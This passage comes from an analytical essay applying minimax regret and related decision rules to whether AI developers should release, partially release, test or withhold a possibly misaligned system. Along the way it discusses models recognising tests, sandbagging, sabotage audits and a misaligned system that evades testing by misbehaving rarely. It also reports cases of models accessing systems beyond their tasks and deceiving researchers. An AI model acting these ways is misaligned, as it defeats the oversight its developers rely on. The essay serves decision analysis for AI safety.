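Both models assume that misalignment kills everyone, but a misaligned system might do much less harm. We can roughly price smaller disasters from what governments spend to prevent deaths. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value of about $10 million per life that American policymakers use. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head (about $86,000, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Jones finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

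Scaling the same figure up to certain death gives an L of $10 million per person for extinction. This is only a rough guide, because what people pay to remove small risks is weak evidence of how they would value the loss of everyone at once.

The figure is more useful for recoverable damage. Jones puts the US mortality risk from Covid-19 at roughly 0.3%. If a misaligned system caused a disaster of that size and people then brought it under control, L would be about $30,000 per person, before counting economic damage. In Jones's earlier model with the low ceiling, the benefit of 10% growth is worth 17 years of consumption, or about $670,000, so minimax regret would favour release by a wide margin. The case for withholding a system that could transform the economy therefore rests mainly on the possibility of a disaster much worse than Covid-19.

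Permanent loss of human control is harder to quantify. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats it as the central danger. The paper measures the downside of caution as the AI services that customers lose when a company moves computing power into safety research. In one scenario, giving up 11.5% of those services during the run-up to the most capable systems cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. But the regulator in the model minimises the chance of catastrophe within a limit on lost services, which doesn't require a value for L, and Gan doesn't give one.

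Losing control of AI might not cause immediate extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes scenarios in which humanity dies out some time after an AI takeover, and examines how much risk a benevolent planner would accept for faster growth after a takeover. It finds that the planner would pay heavily to prevent extinction even if the risk were low.

If people survived a takeover, L would depend on how much they had lost of what they value. In Jones's model with the low ceiling and 10% growth, a takeover that destroyed just over 5% of the value of the future would be enough to make L larger than B. In Bostrom's 1,400-year case without discounting, people now alive have only 40 years each to lose, so L could exceed B only if survivors were far worse off than dead or if future generations also counted.

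### Future generations and infinite stakes

Counting future generations makes extinction much worse, but it can also raise B. Bostrom expects that an aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter engineered diseases, and he thinks the risk of extinction from causes other than AI will probably grow. If aligned AI would protect humanity from these dangers, withholding it also puts the whole future at risk.

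A small calculation shows how these effects compare. Let V be the value of humanity's entire future, and let r be the chance that some other danger will end it unless aligned AI prevents this. Withholding is worth (1 − r) × V whether or not the system is aligned. Release is worth V if it is aligned and 0 if it is misaligned. So

B = r × V and L = (1 − r) × V.

L and B are both proportional to V, so its size doesn't affect how they compare. If r is 10%, L is nine times B. Minimax regret favours release only if other dangers are more likely than not to destroy humanity. The break-even probability is r. The calculation leaves out any improvements aligned AI would make to the future besides making it safer. Improvements that people could never achieve without it would also belong in B.

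Comparing expected values can still justify some risk for the sake of protection. According to *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. This is consistent with the difference between Bostrom's figures and the calculation above, since someone who counts only present lives has less to lose from extinction and more reason to hurry.

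Giving more weight to the future can favour either caution or release. Jones considers AI that brings unlimited consumption, using the low ceiling on wellbeing. When he lowers the discount rate, the break-even probability falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the break-even probability from 30.4% to 91.2%, and the minimax-regret choice switches from withholding to release. Lower mortality keeps adding people to every later generation, and with so little discounting their lives make up most of the total.

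That result depends on population growing faster forever. Jones also considers a world with a fixed number of births each year, no discounting, and AI that doubles the length of life from 100 years to 200. A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's wellbeing, would then accept a risk of up to 50%. B equals L here, so minimax regret gives a tie between releasing and withholding.

Some assumptions make B or L infinite. If wellbeing has no ceiling and AI brings unlimited consumption, B is infinite while L is finite, and minimax regret favours release. If we don't discount the future and AI increases wealth but doesn't reduce mortality, L is infinite while B is finite under Jones's low ceiling on wellbeing, and the rule favours withholding.

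If B and L are both infinite, neither option has a smaller maximum regret, so minimax regret can't choose between them. If the payoffs themselves are infinite, calculating the regret of withholding an aligned system may require subtracting one infinity from another, which is undefined, and the rule then can't be applied. Bostrom avoids the problem by setting aside unusual possibilities that might make expected lifespans infinite with or without superintelligence. Another approach is to calculate both regrets over a very long but finite period and see which is larger as the period grows, though this works only if one of them stays larger.

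### What a delay costs

So far B has been the loss from never having the benefits of aligned AI. But a company that withholds a system this year can usually release it next year. B should then be the loss from having the benefits late, which is normally much smaller.

In Jones's model with the low ceiling, never adopting AI that brings 10% growth loses 17 years of consumption, while adopting it one year late loses about 0.65. If AI also halves the death rate, never adopting it loses 133 years and adopting it one year late loses about 3. L remains 325 in both cases, provided the company never releases the system if it proves misaligned.

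A delay still leads to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom notes, which is about 62 million a year, and releasing the system later cannot bring them back. The table shows how these deaths affect his 1,400-year case, without discounting.

| What withholding leads to | B (years) | L (years) | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence, ever | 1,360 | 40 | Release |
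| Release after one year if aligned, never if misaligned | 34 | 40 | Withhold |
| An aligned system after ten years in either state | 301 | 1,099 | Withhold |

With a one-year delay, about 2.5% of people die before an aligned system can help them, and B falls to 34. If the delay is longer than about 14 months, B exceeds 40 and minimax regret again favors release. This assumes that the company learns the truth while it waits, since otherwise it will face the same choice again.

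The last row shows that extinction would also destroy the large benefits that seemed to justify taking the risk. If people can build an aligned system within ten years, withholding a misaligned one preserves their chance of a 1,400-year life as well as the 40 years they would have had anyway, so L rises from 40 to 1,099. If ten years of further work would produce nothing safe, L would remain 40, and a ten-year delay would be a mistake under minimax regret. Much of the disagreement over Bostrom's conclusion is about whether further work would produce a safe system. Bostrom favours a short pause before deployment under many of his assumptions, but warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

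L cannot be similarly reduced for extinction, because nobody would be left to reverse the decision. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) build this asymmetry into their model of regulation in *Technology Speed Limits*. In the model, a company that scales up a dangerous technology cannot scale it back down, whereas waiting only delays the gains from a good one.

If the damage is recoverable, a company can sometimes correct both mistakes. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can withdraw the model, and L is then only the harm done before and during the withdrawal. Harm on the scale of the pandemic, about $30,000 per person, is close to the cost of delaying 10% growth by a year, which is about $26,000 in Jones's model. If AI would also halve the death rate, a year's delay costs about $118,000, and minimax regret favours release.

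### The developer's regret and society's

These estimates measure gains and losses to society, but a developer also has its own revenue and market position at stake, and it may bear only part of the harm it causes. In one of Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 examples, the developer and society gain equally if a technology is beneficial, but the developer bears only a fraction of the damage if it is harmful. In the running example, the developer's B would still be 100. If it bore a tenth of the damage, its L would be 40, and it would release a system that society should withhold. This happens whenever the developer bears less than a quarter of the harm.

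They can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose an aligned system would bring society 500 units of benefit and a misaligned one would do 400 units of harm. The developer receives only 50 of the 500, because most of the benefit goes to customers, but a serious accident would destroy the company, which is worth 80.

| Example | Whose regret | B | L | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer bears a tenth of the harm | Society | 100 | 400 | Withhold |
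| | Developer | 100 | 40 | Release |
| Developer receives a tenth of the benefit | Society | 500 | 400 | Release |
| | Developer | 50 | 80 | Withhold |

Competition widens the gap. In the earlier example of a rival about to release a similar system, society's B fell to 30 and its L to 50. But the developer still loses any sales that go to the rival. If the developer would lose 60 units of revenue by withholding, and would bear a tenth of the extra harm from its own release, its B is 60 and its L is 5.

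*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a related effect in a model of companies racing to build highly capable AI. In the model, a catastrophe would hurt every company equally, whichever of them caused it. Its size therefore cancels out when each company decides how soon to deploy, so a worse catastrophe does not slow the race.

A government could try to align the two verdicts by making developers pay for the harm they cause. In the running example, a developer liable for more than a quarter of the damage would withhold. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. If it is worth 60 units, its L cannot exceed 60, however large the damage, so with a B of 100 it will release. Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2026 proposal avoids this difficulty by capping how quickly a developer may scale up its technology. They show that their limit performs well even when the regulator doesn't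 know the developer's preferences.

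## Partial and randomised release

Besides releasing its system to everyone or withholding it, the company can release it to a share d of the people who want it. Suppose that benefit and harm both grow in proportion to d. An aligned system then brings a benefit of dB, which is (1 − d)B less than full release would have brought. A misaligned system does dL of harm, all of which the company could have avoided by withholding it.

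As d rises, the regret in the aligned state falls and the regret in the misaligned state rises. The larger of the two is therefore smallest where they are equal:

(1 − d)B = dL, which gives d = B / (B + L).

At that share, both regrets equal BL / (B + L). In the running example, the best share is 100/500, or 20%, and the largest regret is 80.

| Share released | Regret, aligned | Regret, misaligned | Largest regret |
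|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10% | 90 | 40 | 90 |
| 20% | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 30% | 70 | 120 | 120 |
| 100% | 0 | 400 | 400 |

How much partial release improves on withholding depends on how close B and L are. If both are 100, releasing to half the customers cuts the largest regret from 100 to 50. If B is still 100 but L is 10,000, the best share of customers to release to is about 1% and the largest regret is 99, so partial release is barely better than withholding.

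Maximin never selects a split, because the worst payoff from releasing to a share d is −dL, which is highest when d is zero. Maximising expected value almost never requires a split either. The expected value is d × [(1 − p)B − pL], so the company should release to everyone if the probability of misalignment is below the break-even level and to nobody if it is above. With only two options, minimax regret selected the same option as expected value at even odds, but this is no longer true when partial release is possible. At even odds in the running example, full release has an expected value of −150 and a 20% release has −30, so a company maximising expected value would still withhold.

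### Manski's case for diversifying

Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, argues for splitting a population between two policies when nobody knows which is better, much as an investor holds both stocks and bonds. He imagines a disease called x-pox that kills everyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and there is no time to experiment. Taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies. If it gives each treatment to half the population, half will live. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either course. Minimax regret favours the even split because it limits avoidable deaths to half the population.

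He then considers a new policy that would replace a familiar one. The planner knows the welfare W that the familiar policy brings, but knows only that the new policy would bring something between a worst case l and a best case u. Under minimax regret, the share of people who should get the new policy is

(u − W) / (u − l).

If withholding is the familiar policy, with W = 0, and release could bring anything from −400 to 100, the formula gives 100/500, the same 20% as before. The planner needs to know only the two bounds, not how likely any value between them is.

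Manski contrasts this with the common practice of keeping the familiar policy until there is strong evidence for the new one. That practice treats wrongly adopting an innovation as worse than wrongly rejecting it, and he sees no intrinsic reason why a planner should. If an AI catastrophe is harder to reverse than a delay, the company should already have included that difference in B and L, so an extra burden of proof on release would count it twice.

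Diversifying also produces evidence. In one of Manski's examples, a school district compares its usual curriculum with one that adds a summer programme. Under the usual curriculum, students complete an average of 2.7 grades of high school in four years. At first the district knows only that students in the programme will complete between 0 and 4 grades, so it should enrol 32.5% of its students. Each year's results narrow the range, and the share rises to 40%, 50% and 70%. After four years the district knows that students in the programme complete an average of 3.1 grades, and it enrols everyone.

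An AI company could widen access in the same way, but it might learn less from the early results. A student who is going to drop out has no reason to wait until the programme has expanded, whereas a misaligned system might behave well while it has few users and is closely monitored, just as it might when it recognises a test. The company would then see good early results whether the system was aligned or misaligned, so those results wouldn't rule out the worst case.

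Partial release also raises a question of fairness, since one person may get access to the system while another with the same need does not. Manski replies that random selection still gives them the same chance of access. He admits that democracies usually want people in the same position to get the same outcome as well, and require people with the same income and deductions to pay the same tax. But they accept unequal outcomes from random tax audits, jury selection and the American green card lottery.

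### Leaving the decision to chance

Instead of releasing the system to 20% of customers, the company could draw lots, with a 20% chance of releasing it to everyone and an 80% chance of withholding it. If the system is aligned, the company has an 80% chance of a regret of 100. If it is misaligned, the company has a 20% chance of a regret of 400. The expected regret is 80 in both states, the same as with partial release.

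The regret of 80 is only an expected value, though. After the draw, the company has either fully released or fully withheld the system, and its regret could be as high as 400. If we measure regret at that point, the lottery has the same largest regret as full release and is worse than withholding. Similarly, in the x-pox example, an agency that tosses a coin to choose one treatment for everybody has an expected survival rate of 50%, but either everyone lives or everyone dies.

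A finished system is already aligned or misaligned before the company randomly chooses whether to release it, so the company has no opponent from whom it needs to hide its choice. It therefore lacks the reason to randomise that a player has in rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent is trying to predict the player's move.

A lottery is also hard to stick to. Suppose the company draws "release". It has learned nothing new about the system, and if it now chooses between release and withholding, minimax regret favours withholding. If it can hold another lottery, the rule favours that over both, so it should draw again. The company would have to commit in advance to a result that its own rule would give it reason to abandon.

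People harmed by the system could reasonably ask why the company released it, and the number drawn in the lottery has nothing to do with them or the system. Saying that there were good reasons to hold a lottery is a reasonable answer when a medical trial has too few places and someone has to miss out, but here the company could have released the system to fewer people.

A lottery over full release has one advantage over partial release, since everyone ends up with the same access. A company that cares about fairness but also wants to limit its actual losses could choose the 20% of customers who get access by lot. Everyone would then have an equal chance of access, and the largest actual regret would be 80, as long as harm scales with the number of users.

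### The probability that makes the decision hardest

Although minimax regret uses no probabilities, we can calculate which probability of misalignment, p, would give the same largest regret. An imaginary opponent, whom statisticians traditionally call nature, sets p to make the company's expected regret as large as possible. The company sees p and minimises its expected regret. The expected regret of a partial release always lies between those of full release and withholding, so the company need only compare those two.

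If nature chooses 10%, the company releases and expects a regret of 40 (a tenth of 400). If nature chooses 50%, the company withholds and expects 50 (half of 100). The company's expected regret is highest at 20%, where both options give 80. Statisticians call this probability the least favourable prior. Here it equals the break-even probability, B/(B + L), because at any other probability one option is better and the company can reduce its expected regret by choosing it.

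Under the least favourable prior, which gives misalignment a 20% chance, releasing to any share of customers from 0% to 100% has the same expected regret, so the prior alone is not a reason to choose 20%. The 20% share differs from the others only in that its regret is 80 whether or not the system is misaligned.

Critics may find it odd that the implied probability of misalignment falls as the possible loss grows. With B fixed at 100, it drops from 20% to 1% when L rises from 400 to 10,000. A company that learns its system could do 25 times as much damage hasn't learned that the system is more likely to be aligned. Yet its largest regret now equals the regret it would expect if the probability of misalignment were 1% rather than 20%. People who defend personal probabilities want beliefs to depend on evidence and not on the stakes, but this figure depends only on the stakes.

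A defender of minimax regret can say that nature chooses the probability of misalignment to keep the decision difficult, so the figure isn't a belief. When L is very large, a high probability would make the decision easy, because the company would withhold and expect little regret. Nature therefore has to make misalignment rare. The company also becomes more cautious as L grows, with the share it releases falling from 20% to 1%.

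This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the rule can still mislead a company with good evidence, as it could with only two options. If the chance of misalignment is 10% on that evidence and L is 10,000, releasing to 1% of customers has an expected value of about −9, so the company should release to nobody.

### When harm does not scale with the number of users

The case for partial release depends on harm growing in proportion to the share released. That is plausible if a misaligned system gives each user slightly bad advice, but much less so if a single user could steal a copy, or if the system could use one customer's account to spread to other computers. If any release of a misaligned system causes the whole loss, the regret in that state is 400 however few people have access, and the company should withhold as before. Manski makes a similar exception for carbon emissions, which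 affect the whole planet wherever they occur.

There are also cases in between. Suppose that even the smallest release of a misaligned system causes a fraction f of the loss, and that the rest grows with d. The two regrets are then equal when

d = (B − fL) / (B + (1 − f)L).

| Loss caused by even the smallest release | Best share | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80 |
| 10% | 13% | 87 |
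| 20% | 4.8% | 95.2 |
| 25% or more | 0% | 100 |

In the running example, partial release loses all its advantage once a quarter of the harm comes with the first users. This threshold falls as L grows relative to B, and is 1% if L is 10,000. The argument for partial release is therefore weakest for the systems that could do the most damage.

An AI system can cause harm without being released. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the intrusion until a week later. If a company would run the same risk whether or not it released the system, that harm cancels out of the regret calculation, like the harm from a rival's release, so f should include only the harm that release would add.

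Benefits may not scale evenly either, which can strengthen the case for partial release. Suppose that a fifth of customers would account for 60% of the benefits but only 20% of the harm. By releasing to five-sevenths of that group, or about 14% of all customers, the company could reduce its maximum regret to 57. Choosing those customers deliberately would work better than drawing them by lot, but it would sacrifice the fairness of giving everyone an equal chance.

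### Limiting what the system can decide

A company can also release a system to everyone but restrict what the system knows or does. Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study this in *Friend or Foe* with the example of a hospital deciding which patients should receive a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The hospital knows what proportion of each group needs treatment, but not which patients. An AI might be able to identify them. An aligned AI helps the hospital find the right patients, while a misaligned one steers it towards the wrong ones.

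For each set of limits on the AI, the two economists calculate a best case, in which the AI is aligned and the data are as useful as possible, and a worst case, in which both work against the hospital. They then plot the frontier of combinations where the hospital can improve one case only by making the other worse.

In the 2025 version, the hospital controls only which facts about patients the AI can use. The AI reports how those facts relate to the need for treatment, and the hospital treats anyone whose reported chance of needing it is at least half. A misaligned AI can lie, but its report must match the proportions that the hospital already knows. Suppose 25% of patients need treatment, and the AI sees only a fact that separates 1% of patients from the other 99%. It can then cause the hospital to mistreat at most 1% of patients, because a claim that most of the 99% need treatment would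 contradict the known 25%. That 1% works like the released share d, in that as it grows, the best case improves by exactly as much as the worst case deteriorates.

The hospital risks a larger loss relative to its possible gain when between a third and two-thirds of a group need treatment, because a misaligned AI then has more room to lie. If 40% of patients need treatment, the AI can report that nobody in one 40% subgroup does and that two-thirds of the remaining patients do, which matches the known total. But if in fact everyone in that subgroup needs treatment and nobody else does, the hospital will treat the other 60% of patients, none of whom need it. It risks losing 0.6 for a possible gain of 0.4. Up to a "hedge point", where the hospital can gain or lose 0.2, the possible loss grows at the same rate as the possible gain. Beyond that point, raising the possible gain by another 0.2 raises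 the possible loss by 0.4.

The revised *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) lets the hospital fix how many patients to treat in each group, so the AI chooses only which ones. The misaligned AI can no longer expand treatment to 60% of patients. The hospital now stands to gain or lose 0.4, the hedge point disappears, and the frontier is straight again.

Limiting how many patients the AI can choose reduces the possible loss, but it reduces the possible gain equally. Restricting the AI's information can make the possible loss smaller than the possible gain. Suppose that 4/9 of patients would benefit from treatment. If the AI has unlimited information and chooses 4/9 of patients, the hospital gains or loses 4/9. Suppose instead that the hospital lets the AI choose only a sixth of patients, and supplies data that might identify patients who are certain to benefit but cannot single out any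 group with less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting. In the best case, all the chosen patients benefit and the payoff is 1/6. In the worst case, a third of them benefit and the payoff is −1/18, so the possible loss is a third of the possible gain.

For groups that are unlikely to benefit, the best policy allows data that can be conclusive about benefit and may restrict data that could be conclusive about harm. For groups that are likely to benefit, it does the reverse. The 2025 version derives the best restrictions only for groups where at most a third of patients need treatment, while the 2026 version covers every group. The 2026 version also finds that the hospital should rely on the AI first for groups whose known odds of benefit are closest to even. In an example with three age groups, 70% of patients aged 40 to 75 would benefit, compared with 10% of those over 75. As the hospital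 grows more worried about the worst case, it stops using the AI for patients over 75 before it stops for those aged 40 to 75.

Fudenberg and Liang's hospital does not minimise maximum regret but maximises a weighted average of the best and worst cases, a rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951. When the exchange is one for one, a hospital that gives more weight to the best case relies on the AI fully, and one that gives more weight to the worst case ignores it. A hospital using minimax regret would go halfway, if we count only the two extreme cases as states. In the group where 4/9 of patients would benefit, it would let the AI choose 2/9.

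The result suggests that an AI company might gain more by restricting what its system can do than by restricting the number of users. But the hospital can restrict its AI this way only because it knows how much harm its data could help the AI cause. Nobody knows a comparable limit on the harm from a general-purpose system that can browse the web and write its own code. The model also covers a single decision, and its misaligned AI has goals exactly opposite to the hospital's, which is more extreme than most failures of alignment would be.

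### Deciding by expected value

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) use probabilities to work out when a person should delegate decisions to an AI whose values may differ from hers. They prove that she should trust it with every possible decision only if it is almost perfectly aligned and she would defer to its beliefs. For a particular kind of decision, she may do better by delegating to a misaligned AI if it knows more or has better options than she does.

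In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. If she decides, she opens it and earns 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before choosing. If he shared her values, his choices would earn her 2.33 on average, and she should let him decide. But he is equally likely to value every payoff 4 higher or 3 lower than she does, which reduces her average to 1.92. She loses more from his misalignment (0.42) than she gains from his knowledge (0.33), so she should decide for herself.

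In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice but can reach two boxes that she can't. She earns an average of 0.67 from her three boxes, and he earns an average of 1.9 from his five. She should delegate to him as long as his fee is below 1.23. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with more options could also reach much worse boxes.

This approach also leads to a form of partial release, in which the company allows the system to do only some tasks. Here, though, the company decides about each task separately and needs a probability for every way the system's values might be wrong. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could learn by trial and error when to delegate, but warn that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

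### OpenAI's decisions about Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI made two decisions that resemble the options in this section. It based them on its safety framework and the models' behaviour, not on a comparison of regrets.

In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it gave the model that rating. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company would make the model broadly available but limit its most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. According to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*, OpenAI planned to offer those features next through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work.

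OpenAI therefore restricted one set of capabilities and let the public use the rest. People who defend computer systems may gain the most from the restricted features, so giving them early access could preserve much of the benefit. Other users lose some of that benefit, and OpenAI warned that its safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse.

The safeguards are also imperfect. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with prohibited requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the time. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once in 59% of cases. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can block a user who keeps trying. Still, one success could be enough to produce an attack that other people can copy, and having fewer users doesn't reduce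 that harm proportionally.

Choosing trustworthy testers reduces misuse but does not make a misaligned system aligned. OpenAI tested separately for unauthorised actions by giving the models difficult tasks and checking whether they entered systems that were off limits. The National CIO Review reports that Astra kept to its task, while GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in its public version, tried to reach decoy targets in 56% of comparable tests. Astra often recognised that it was being tested, which makes its good result harder to interpret.

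Later that month, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

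Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, so when GPT-6.1 was withheld they lost only its improvements over that model. OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI intends it to be its most capable model for complex professional work. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on a test of professional tasks at less than a third of the cost. If GPT-6.1 would have brought similar gains, B was the value of having them several weeks earlier. L is much harder to estimate, because nobody outside the company knows what GPT-6.1 would have done with millions of users.

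OpenAI made GPT-6.2 Astra available to paying subscribers and outside developers with extended monitoring and tighter filters for dangerous requests, rather than returning to a less capable system. InfoCity reports that OpenAI again rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, and that it is the company's first public model rated High for its ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems for a time, and Bloomberg reports that it resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

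## Testing and waiting before the decision

A company that cannot tell whether its system is aligned can test the system and release it only if it passes. Let a be the chance that a misaligned system passes, b the chance that an aligned one fails, and c the cost of testing. If an aligned system fails, the company withholds it and loses B. If a misaligned system passes, the company releases it and causes a loss of L. The company pays for the test either way, so its expected regret is

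bB + c if the system is aligned, and aL + c if it is misaligned.

In the running example, suppose a misaligned system has a 10% chance of passing, an aligned one has a 20% chance of failing, and testing costs 5 units.

| Option | Regret, aligned | Regret, misaligned | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Withhold | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Release to 20% of customers | 80 | 80 | 80 |
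| Test, then release if it passes | 25 | 45 | 45 |

Testing does better than any option without a test. Its regret figures are averages over the possible results, like those for a lottery over release. If a misaligned system passes, the actual regret is 405, so a company that refused to average would never rely on an imperfect test.

Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, calculate how much a planner should pay for more evidence. The planner has one noisy estimate of a policy's net benefit and can adopt the policy, reject it or pay for a second study first. Under minimax regret, she adopts it if the estimate is far enough above zero, rejects it if the estimate is far enough below, and pays for the study if the estimate lies in between. That middle range narrows as the study's cost rises. Each estimate therefore has a break-even cost, and she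 should pay for the study if it costs less than that. In the running example, the company should pay up to 40 for the test, because testing also leaves 40 units of regret in the misaligned state, and the total then equals the 80 from partial release.

More study is not always worthwhile under the rule. Epanomeritakis and Viviano applied it to 42 evaluations of cash transfer programmes, assuming that each would lead to a $10 million rollout. The median break-even cost of a second study was about $3,500, and a second study costing $500,000 would be worthwhile for only three programmes. Under maximin, the planner would never adopt a policy, whatever the evidence, because any policy could turn out to be harmful.

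Their calculation leaves out the benefits people lose while they wait for a result, which is reasonable if the policy will last much longer than the study. A frontier AI system may be out of date within a year, so the delay could matter more. In the running example, though, some delay would not raise the test's largest regret, because that regret occurs when the system is misaligned, and waiting then loses no benefits. The company could lose up to a quarter of an aligned system's benefits through delay before the regret in the aligned state reached 45.

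### Choosing the pass mark

The company can usually make a test stricter, which lowers the chance a that a misaligned system passes but raises the chance b that an aligned one fails. Under minimax regret, the best pass mark is the one at which bB equals aL, because the two expected regrets are then the same. In the running example, this means an aligned system should be four times as likely to fail as a misaligned one is to pass.

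The table shows different pass marks for the same test. The scores of aligned and misaligned systems are assumed to follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres about 2.1 standard deviations apart.

| Misaligned system passes (a) | Aligned system fails (b) | Regret, aligned | Regret, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.9% | 13.1% | 18.1 | 68.5 |
| 10% | 20% | 25 | 45 |
| 6.7% | 26.7% | 31.7 | 31.7 |
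| 2.3% | 45.1% | 50.1 | 14.1 |

A somewhat stricter test would therefore reduce the largest regret from 45 to about 32. An even stricter test would block so many aligned systems that the largest regret would rise again.

Scientists often require a result to be significant at the 5% level, which limits the chance of accepting a useless innovation to 5%. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes Tetenov's 2012 analysis of this convention. In his standard model, a planner who follows it acts as if the regret from adopting a bad innovation counted about 102 times as much as the regret from rejecting a good one. At the 1% level, the weight is about 970. A company that used either threshold to decide whether to release a system would be placing the kind of extra burden of proof on release that Manski rejects.

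### When a misaligned system passes

If aligned and misaligned systems both pass with probability q, the result gives no information about alignment. The expected regret is then (1 − q)B + c if the system is aligned and qL + c if it is misaligned. These are the expected regrets of a lottery that releases the system with probability q, plus the cost of the test, c. Decision theorists call an option dominated if another does at least as well in every state and better in some. Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus that people should discard dominated options when they can identify them at no cost. The lottery dominates this test because its expected regret is 5 units lower in both states.

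The result can also be much worse than that of a well-chosen lottery. The test's largest regret is 85 at the best value of q, which is 20%. If developers design a test that aligned systems usually pass, q will be higher, and at 80% the largest regret is 325.

A misaligned system that recognises the test might pass more often than an aligned one. If it passes 90% of the time and aligned systems fail 20% of the time, the largest regret from releasing only after a pass is 0.9 × 400 + 5 = 365, so withholding is far better. In theory, the company could do better still by releasing the system only if it failed, which has a largest regret of 85. But a misaligned system that knew about this policy could fail on purpose.

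A system's chance of passing may therefore depend on its own strategy. In a model from *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), a misaligned system that cannot distinguish 1,000 tests from real use does best by misbehaving about once in 1,000 tasks, which gives it a 37% chance of passing every test.

With costs of 5, testing is better than withholding in the running example only if a is below 23.75%. The available evidence cannot establish that. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried Anthropic's auditing methods on five models. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But even if a were 60%, auditors would catch all three about 6% of the time. They would need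 to catch 12 out of 12 to show with 95% confidence that a was below 23.75%. The researchers also hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result is weak evidence about models that hide their sabotage.

Hidden behaviour is harder to find. *AuditBench* (2026) cites an exercise in which three of four teams discovered an objective that researchers had concealed in a model. A miss rate of one in four would put *a* at 25% and the largest regret at 105, slightly worse than withholding, though four teams are too few to give a reliable rate. *AuditBench* also reports that testers who could see only a model's inputs and outputs failed to identify models that were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

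*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a trial round in which testers spent 40 person-hours on five models. They correctly judged that the three honest models were probably not sandbagging. They found errors in another model's coding answers that looked obviously deliberate, but they could not consistently reproduce the results. They concluded that the evidence was "suspicious but not conclusive". A company raises a if it treats such a result as a pass, and b if it treats it as a failure.

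A 2026 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expressed uncertainty about whether existing assessment methods would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year later. The post expressed less concern about current models, which seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever the assessment found. That judgement depends on a prior, so a company that uses minimax regret because it has no credible prior cannot rely on it.

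If the company knows only that a is between 10% and 100%, it has to treat each value as a possible state. At 100%, releasing after a pass has a regret of 405. Releasing to fewer people after a pass does not make the test worthwhile, because a could be 80%. Misaligned systems would then pass exactly as often as aligned ones, and the result would give no information. The company's largest regret is therefore at least 80 plus the cost of testing, no matter how it uses the result, whereas without a test it could limit its largest regret to 80.

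Under minimax regret, the test has value only if the company can put an upper bound on *a*. As with the poll, more evidence of the same kind does not provide one.

### Acting on the result

Suppose the system passes a test with the original error rates of 10% and 20%. Misalignment is now less plausible but still possible, and the company has no prior to update. If it applies minimax regret again after seeing the result, the regrets are the same as before the test, so it withholds the system. It would do the same if the system had failed. A company that decided this way would ignore every imperfect test, so it would have no reason to run one.

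Epanomeritakis and Viviano avoid the problem by assuming the decision maker commits to a rule before seeing the results. Regulators do this when they set the standard for approving a drug before a clinical trial. An AI company could also publish its pass mark before testing and agree to follow the result.

Halpern and Leung's *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2016) offers a way to respond to evidence without such a commitment. Decision makers give each probability distribution they consider possible a weight between 0 and 1, and reduce the weights of distributions under which the evidence was less likely. They then choose the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

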